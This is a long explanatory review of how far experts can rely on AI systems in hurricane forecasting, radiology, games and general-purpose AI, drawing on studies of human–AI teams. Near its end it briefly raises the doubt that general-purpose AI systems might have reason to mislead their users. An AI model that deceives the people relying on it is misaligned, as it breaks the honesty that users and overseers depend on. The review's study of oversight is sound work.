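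This weakness is easy to recognise because the model consistently makes storms too weak. This is probably because, when a storm's exact position is uncertain, a model can reduce its average error by spreading the strong winds over a wider area, which lowers the peak. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a second AI system that learns the first one's intensity errors and corrects them. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the system performed about as well as the leading models in tests on 2025 storms it had not trained on. Lowry says the correction cut the intensity error to a third. The system does not yet correct the model's multi-scenario forecasts, which forecasters use most.

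### Storms stronger than any in the data

The main doubt about AI models is whether they can forecast the storms that matter most. The equations in a physics-based model still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, but a model trained on past weather may have had no similar storm to learn from. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explains that researchers use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the historical record.

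Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a gap on purpose in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained five versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. For another, they removed every sample containing a storm of Category 3 or higher anywhere in the world, and for others they removed such storms only in particular regions. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

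The model could not forecast storms stronger than any it had seen in training. But it showed promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another, according to envfluids, the research group's website. A storm unprecedented in the Atlantic may therefore be easier to forecast if the Pacific has had similar ones. DeepMind's training records include storms from other oceans that were at least as strong as Melissa, so Melissa did not test its model's ability to extrapolate.

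The experiment is a harsh test because the model had to extrapolate across a gap of about 40 knots, from the top of Category 2 (95 knots) to the bottom of Category 5 (137 knots). The next record-breaking hurricane will probably exceed the old record by much less. FourCastNet was also an early model that gave a single forecast, while newer models give a range of scenarios.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these newer models on 178 cyclones. One was FGN, the type of model DeepMind uses for cyclones. It gave a better range of positions than ECMWF's physics-based system for 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that could be compared. But the peak winds it predicted were too weak, and the spread of its scenarios did not match its errors, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that an outcome in 5% of the scenarios has a 5% chance of happening.

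The weak winds seem to conflict with the model's good intensity record at the Center, possibly because Chalumeau and colleagues took wind speeds from the model's global weather maps, which are too coarse to show the strongest winds near a storm's centre. DeepMind also trained its cyclone model directly on records of storm intensity.

Results for heat are more encouraging. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that AI models that generate many scenarios forecast record-breaking heat over land better than ECMWF's physics-based system, in every region and at every forecast range they considered. They think earlier studies favoured physics-based models on extremes because those studies evaluated single forecasts. A single best guess tends to average out extremes that a set of scenarios can include.

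This doesn't refute Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks a local record may be only slightly above the old record and common elsewhere, so a model can often learn about it from other places' data. But nobody can yet test these models on a storm stronger than any observed. Physics-based models are therefore worth keeping in the blend as insurance, even in seasons when they don't improve the average forecast.

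### Forecasters who can't explain the model

Many forecasters trust the model's results but aren't comfortable with how it works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters "like to know *why* you're getting the right answer". Lowry calls the model the best he has ever seen, but also a black box. Franklin, whose own analysis put it first for the 2025 season, told KION that it is in some ways harder to use than the older models. These are the views of a few prominent people, so they don't show what most forecasters think.

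DeepMind can't fully explain the model's accuracy either, and calls the reason an open research question. The model forecasts intensity well using data points 28 km apart, although scientists had thought this required a very detailed grid.

New models usually take years to refine, but forecasters accepted this one after a season of comparisons with actual storms. For everyday use, that record is probably better evidence than an explanation would be. An explanation would be more useful for a storm unlike any in the record, because forecasters could use it to judge whether the patterns the model relies on should still hold.

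The track record is also specific to one version of the model. Lowry says that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, while physics-based models get an update once a year at best. DeepMind was already running an experimental successor in September 2026. Stockfish's developers could recalibrate a new network within two weeks with two million new games, but hurricane forecasters can't produce storms on demand. They can test a new version on past storms it was not trained on, but they have to wait for the next season to see how it performs in live use.

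## Medical image reading: when doctors cannot tell which judgment is right

When radiologists disagree with an AI system about a scan, they do not get the quick feedback that hurricane forecasters get, and they have no proof to run through a checker.

AI systems outperform many radiologists on some reading tasks. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one commercial system was more accurate than 61% of 101 radiologists at reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in test sets. But in a review it cites, AI performed about as well as radiologists had when they originally read the scans in real screening programmes.

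### One-sided feedback

If a radiologist suspects cancer, the patient has further tests, which usually show whether the suspicion was right. If the radiologist dismisses an AI warning, the patient goes home without those tests. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses ten warnings a year and a colleague who rightly dismisses ten may therefore notice no difference at work. The radiologist's decision determines which cases get a confirmed answer, which economists call the selective labels problem.

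For many chest conditions, no definitive test exists. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only with imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how professional radiologists use AI predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. For some X-rays, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each condition from the image alone. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw 50 examples of its output.

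Because the true diagnoses were mostly unavailable, five experienced chest specialists read every case. A condition counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel that could be wrong, although the main results held under several other definitions.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have beaten 86% of them. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

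On average, the AI's help did not change radiologists' performance because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI's help when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. First, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. On a scale where 1 means giving evidence its full weight, they gave their own view 0.88 and the AI's prediction 0.26. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI advice, also found that people underweight it. But this error can't explain why some predictions made radiologists perform worse, because someone who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

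The second error can explain it. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that this patient has it. The AI's prediction is 30%.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has the condition, while the AI estimates 30%. The AI's 30% would be high for an average patient, but it is rather low for a patient with a visible shadow, because the AI has taken the shadow into account too. If 40% of past patients with this combination of estimates had the condition, the radiologist should lower the estimate from 50% to 40%.

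A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence in effect makes a different calculation:

1. The average patient's odds of having the condition are 1 to 9, or 0.11.
2. The AI's 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, which is about 3.9 times as high.
3. The radiologist multiplies their own odds, 1 to 1, by 3.9. The result is odds of 3.9 to 1, or a 79% chance.

Giving the AI too little weight reduces this mistake but doesn't remove it. With the weight of 0.26 from the experiment, the multiplier falls from 3.9 to about 1.4, and the radiologist's estimate still rises from 50% to 59% when it should have fallen. The weight of 0.88 on the radiologist's own view makes no difference here because it leaves even odds unchanged.

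Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25%, ignoring the overlap would push the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining cases, it rose by about 3 points. The two increases together roughly cancel the gain.

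AI assistance has had disappointing results in other kinds of imaging too. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found that AI assistance did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists.

### When the suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists would follow bad advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

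| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that wrong AI suggestions misled even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, though less than they misled the less experienced readers.

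These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice. Ten correct suggestions in a row encourage trust, and the later error rate of 30% was high. The experiment also had no round without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 the readers would have graded correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the numbers directly to real tools.

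Experience protected readers more in a small 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. False AI alarms cut the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with and without the false alarms.

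Dratsch's readers seem to have trusted the AI too much and Agarwal's too little. The set-ups differed, since Dratsch's readers saw a definite grade after a series of correct ones, while Agarwal's saw probabilities. RSNA mentions showing probabilities as a possible safeguard against following bad advice, but Agarwal's radiologists saw them and still did worse when the AI was uncertain, so probabilities alone are not enough.

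### Who gains from the AI's help?

A hospital might try to give AI assistance only to the doctors who benefit from it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to identify these doctors, using data on 140 radiologists from the same research project as Agarwal's experiment. On a 100-point scale, the effect of AI assistance on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point decrease to an 8.9-point increase. The radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

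Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit from AI. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either. A careless analysis would have suggested that they did, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will probably do better on the same cases the second time, whether or not the AI helps. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another.

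The AI's own mistakes had a larger effect. Assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's estimate, but their error rose by 17 points in the rare cases when the prediction was off by more than 80 points.

Knowing one's own accuracy may also help. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the radiologist data, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy.

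### Growing agreement in a hospital

Doctors might learn to use AI better over years, but experiments last only hours or weeks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

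The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right. They may also have stopped checking as carefully, since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a weak measure of how well scans are read because many other things affect whether a patient dies.

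### MASAI: dividing the work in advance

Screening programmes can instead set rules for how doctors and AI share the work. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI's risk scores determined the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to look at the marks only after reading the images themselves.

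The final results came out in January 2026, after the researchers had followed all the women for two years. They include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. The table combines figures from Hernström and colleagues; Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026); and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

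| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the reduction could be due to chance. The result still meets the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

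Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors would presumably have found many of the rest of these cancers at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early, non-invasive cancers, which suggests that the AI was not mainly finding harmless disease. Two years of follow-up can't show whether earlier detection saved lives.

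Larger studies without random assignment point the same way. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Slightly fewer women were called back for tests when AI was used. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening.

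### Do rules succeed where judgment fails?

MASAI doesn't fully answer this question because its rule determined only how many radiologists read each mammogram. The radiologists could see the risk score while reading and made the final decision. The protocol required them to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of that group. The trial therefore tested a fixed rule and case-by-case judgment together.

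Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should lead them to raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is more common among high-scoring ones should help them miss fewer cancers.

Other trials have kept the two judgments more separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a preset limit, the case went to a joint review even if neither radiologist was worried. This worked better than ordinary double reading. But Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which adding AI to a single radiologist found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI may have gained more because its radiologists saw the AI's information, or because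 it used different software.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign chest X-rays, given how the radiologists in their experiment behaved. Most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. If a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should take part in about half of all cases. Nobody has tried this policy on patients, and radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

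A screening programme can test whether a fixed rule works, which is an advantage even if the rule is no better than good individual judgment. The MASAI researchers could do this with totals collected by following everyone for two years, without knowing which radiologist was right to dismiss which warning. Researchers can also test rules on past readings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* estimates that one rule would have cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that double reading had found, while a more cautious rule would have cut it by 37% and missed none.

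An AI system with good overall results can still do poorly on one kind of case. In MASAI, invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the only major type that AI-supported screening found less often than standard screening (31 cases versus 40). The difference could easily be chance, and an earlier study did not find that these cancers tend to get low AI scores. If they did, MASAI's rule would make them more likely to be missed, because only one radiologist reads a mammogram with a low score, and that radiologist already expects to find nothing.

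## How people learn where a mostly better system fails

KataGo's trouble with rings affects fewer than one game in 1,000, and players used the program for years without noticing it. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, a user needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). One failure rarely reveals a pattern, and the same chance of seeing three takes about twice as many cases.

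| The system fails in | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 5 | 14 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 63,000 |

At 20 cases a day, 3,000 cases take 150 working days. These figures also depend on the user always finding out who was right. A radiologist who found out in only one case in ten would need 30,000 cases.

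Every success raises the user's trust. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 cases contain no failure at all, and a user with that record would reasonably consider the system almost perfect. The record is good evidence, but only about the kinds of cases the user has seen. A user who doesn't know that other kinds exist will trust the system on those too.

### Guessing from the cases one has seen

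*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people extend their trust from one task to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks.

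Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that were likely to. Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones did. A program trained on the judgments predicted that a person had, on average, a 46% chance of revising an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to make people doubt the model's chemistry, while a right answer made little difference.

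It is sensible to assume that a person who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one. AI systems don't always follow that pattern. One model in the study worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a simple sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues show that a better system can do worse in use when people misjudge what it can do. In their example, system A can do only arithmetic. System B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user gives A only arithmetic but, after seeing B solve a hard calculus problem, gives B equal numbers of all three kinds of question. A then gets everything right, while B gets a third wrong.

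The researchers then compared how eight real models performed with what people would expect of them. GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight when a user would rely on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right. It ranked last when the user required 99%, but that ranking means little because the eight scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are also long out of date. The calculus example is more useful than the rankings because it applies to any system whose abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty.

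### Judging a partner by a few moves

In hand-and-brain chess, one teammate names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 club players each play a game with an AI teammate and choose their role on every turn. The teammate was Maia, an engine trained to imitate people. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia chooses the same move as a human player more than half the time. Maia played at the level of an average club player, but the researchers didn't tell the participants how strong it was.

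Some players changed their minds after very little evidence. One attributed a change of strategy to an early move that lost a knight, and from then on tried to limit what the AI could do. Another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose. A third couldn't judge the AI's moves in the time available and kept relying on it because it might be calculating further ahead. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes an earlier version with eight players, some of whom took unexpected moves as a sign of superior insight.

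One player tested the AI by letting it choose the piece type on a turn when a piece was under attack, to see whether it would respond to the threat. Using a case with an obvious answer is an easy way to check a partner, but it can reveal only gross incompetence.

Players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. The moves after a switch were worse, losing an average of 79 centipawns compared with 60. Switching may not have caused this, since players may have switched when they were already confused. Yang reported more switching in complex positions, but the larger study found no significant difference in how critical the positions were before a switch.

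Maia was weaker than the best of these players, so the study doesn't show how people treat a superhuman partner. If the engine were much stronger, players who took a strange move for insight would usually be right, which would make its occasional real blunders even harder to recognise.

### Which failures people can learn

People learn where a system fails if the failures are frequent and follow a simple rule. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a verdict. The worker could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct verdict but earned nothing. The correct verdicts were random, so nobody could get better at the task. Workers could only make money by learning when Marvin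 was wrong, and they got feedback after every object.

With practice, the average worker came close to the best possible strategy. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money by trusting it on small blue ones. After learning to avoid that, the worker wrongly trusted Marvin on a small red one again, and only then concluded that colour didn't matter.

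The researchers varied the failure region, with 25 workers in each version:

- Workers scored lower when the region had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, than when it had one.
- They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.
- If Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the region, and never outside it, workers still learned but found it harder to trust him.
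- If he failed on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it, they barely improved. The share choosing the better action stayed close to 50%.

The last result is discouraging for users of partly repaired systems such as KataGo, whose remaining errors on rings no longer follow a simple rule.

The game also made learning much easier than most real work does. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the learning look better than it was. *Beyond Accuracy* is still one of the few studies of its kind. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

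### When an update moves the failures

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used the same game to study updates. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, so always accepting his advice earned nothing on average. After 75 of the 150 rounds, his accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, while for others it also made Marvin fail on objects he used to get right.

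The first group earned more after the update. The second group earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the system's weaknesses again.

In the paper's medical example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose she used to catch 40 of the old system's 50 errors per 1,000 patients, leaving 10. If all 20 of the new system's errors concern elderly patients, whose results she no longer questions, she and the system together make at least twice as many mistakes as before.

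Ordinary retraining can cause this. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The retrained versions were more accurate overall, but they were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the old versions had got right. The increase in training data was extreme, so most updates are probably less disruptive. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible with the old versions, and up to a point this reduced accuracy only slightly.

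Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it introduces no new errors where the user trusts the system. But a compatible update can still leave users with an outdated rule, such as rejecting KataGo's evaluation of every ring of stones. In the game Bansal's team used, rejecting a correct verdict forfeits only 4 cents, while accepting a wrong one costs 16. When overruling the system is itself dangerous, users need to know which errors the developers have fixed as well as which are new.

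### Teaching people the failure regions

If experience is too slow, someone who has analysed the system's errors can teach people where it fails. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people judge a new case by the most similar ones they remember, and chose teaching examples on that basis. Participants answered questions about short texts and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw what similar questions had in common and wrote down a lesson for themselves.

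About half of the participants correctly identified where the AI failed, and they did better than the others afterwards. Attentiveness may explain part of this difference, since attentive people would be more likely both to find the pattern and to answer well.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore gave people the rule instead of asking them to work it out:

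1. An algorithm searched past cases for groups in which people relied on the AI too much or too little.
2. A language model described each group in words.
3. The algorithm looked for cases that fitted the description but lay outside the group, or the reverse, and the language model revised the description. For example, "the highway during the night" became an uncongested highway at night, after the search turned up busy city streets.
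4. Users practised on an example from each group, then saw the description, the accuracy of people and AI on such cases, and advice on whether to rely on the AI.

The researchers tested this on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants also saw live recommendations on when to use the AI's answer. All participants knew the AI's overall accuracy.

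| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons helped with the traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally good, but made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was too far ahead of the participants there, and that its written explanations often already showed which answers were uncertain. If the first reason is right, such lessons may do little for experts whose system is much better than they are.

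The method also needs a collection of cases with known answers, and the failures must be common enough to appear in it. In tests of the algorithm, the researchers required each group to contain at least 1% of the cases, so a group containing only one in 1,000 would be too small.

### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

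| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to an AI that outperformed people lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both of the following tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI scored by itself. Across the pooled experiments, showing people the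 AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The pooled experiments measured average performance, so they don't show that people should stop supervising systems that outperform them. Supervisors are often there to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a person adds 20 ordinary errors per 1,000 cases but catches half of the disasters, which occur once in 1,000 cases. Supervision is worthwhile if one disaster is as bad as more than 40 ordinary errors. An experiment with 30 cases per participant would almost never show this benefit, because each participant would have only a 3% chance of encountering a disaster. It also wouldn't show whether people catch half of the disasters, and someone who has seen thousands of successes may well miss a rare failure.

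The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback. In those conditions, the average g for the human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was +0.12. Without feedback it was −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

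The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, and with both it was +0.30. A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations go with wrong answers only if they find out which answers were wrong. However, the +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Even if the effect is real, feedback would help hurricane forecasters more than radiologists, who often never learn the correct diagnosis.

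In over 95% of the set-ups, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but could easily be due to chance.

A person's judgment can contain useful information even when the person is bad at combining it with the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Groups that combined people's and AI systems' diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that combining judgments from people and language models doesn't always work.

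The pooled results are therefore good evidence against letting someone who performs worse than the system, and gets no feedback, make the final decision on every case, but they are weak evidence about supervisors who have learned a specific kind of case the system gets wrong and overrule it only there.

### Four ways to find a failure region

Somebody has to find a failure region before anyone can teach it. Researchers and users in the fields described so far have done this in four ways:

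| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Failures that are common in practice | Rare failures, and those where users never learn the truth |
| Deliberate attack | Rare failures that nobody would meet by chance | How often they occur in practice, or that none are left |
| Comparison with exact truth | The actual error rate, including errors nobody suspected | Anything about cases where the truth is unavailable |
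| Disagreement between systems | Cases where at least one system is wrong | Errors that the systems share |

Ordinary use reveals failures much better when users pool what they see. A thousand people with three cases each have, between them, the same 95% chance of meeting a one-in-1,000 failure as one person with 3,000 cases. But each of them is likely to see at most one odd result, so someone has to collect the reports. Biologists did something like this with AlphaFold's ipTM score. Users had noticed its flaw before Dunbrack explained it.

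An attacker, such as the adversary that beat KataGo, can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. But a successful attack shows only that a failure is possible, so to decide how much to worry, a user also has to know how often the situation arises, for example from records of ordinary games. A failed attack is weak reassurance, since a new adversary got past each repair of KataGo.

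When exact answers are available, a computer can check a system's output on millions of cases and find even rare errors. Checking Leela against chess tablebases revealed mistakes that were far too rare for a player to find by chance. But exact answers tend to exist only for the simpler cases. A low error rate with four pieces on the board doesn't guarantee a low one with thirty, and AlphaFold's record on proteins whose structures experimenters have solved may not hold for the rest.

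Anyone can compare two systems on the cases they care about, because the comparison doesn't require exact answers. Suppose two systems each get 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01% of questions, so the questions where they disagree include 99% of each system's errors. If joint errors are ten times as common, that share falls to 90%.

An overlap of that size is realistic. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), language models had to work out what a teammate was thinking in the card game Hanabi. Because some teammates were harder to read than others, the models would be expected to err together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Using different models didn't remove the overlap.

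The 10% of errors that go undetected are also likely to cluster in cases that are hard for both systems or were absent from both systems' training. Large rings were such a case in Go, so a player who compared KataGo with other programs could have found that they all agreed.

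## Do the same conditions hold for general-purpose AI?

General-purpose language models answer questions on almost any subject, and agents built on them carry out long jobs such as writing software or running experiments. In the narrow fields, five conditions helped experts judge when to trust a system:

1. People can check an output more cheaply than the system can produce it, as with a proof in Lean.
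2. The developers trained the system's confidence scores against known truth, as with AlphaFold's pLDDT.
3. Users soon find out whether the system was right, as hurricane forecasters do.
4. The task stays the same, and people agree on how to measure success.
5. The system has no reason to mislead its users.

In late 2026, general-purpose systems meet the first three conditions for only some tasks. They mostly fail the fourth, and the fifth is in doubt.

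### Checking a program instead of trusting it

Formal proofs can also cover software. A person writes a specification, which formally states what a program must do, and an AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. If Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to read the program to know that it meets the specification, so people can review the specification instead. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers this a practical way to oversee AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to follow. One of Miranda's examples is the cloud provider AWS, which uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what.

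The specification can still be wrong, like a misformalised theorem. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. To rule that out, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input. Two conditions are enough for sorting, but writing down everything a hospital's records system should do is far harder.

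Some scientific work allows similar checks. A proof can show that a simulation solves its equations to a stated accuracy, or that a statistical result follows from its assumptions. Showing that the equations describe a real protein requires an experiment.

Miranda suspects that mathematics could in principle express most of what people care about, even love. That wouldn't make the method practical, because it saves work only when the specification is much easier to judge than the answer.

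Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to a test described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which an agent was given the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had a computing budget but no scientific help. The human authors reviewed and rejected both of its papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

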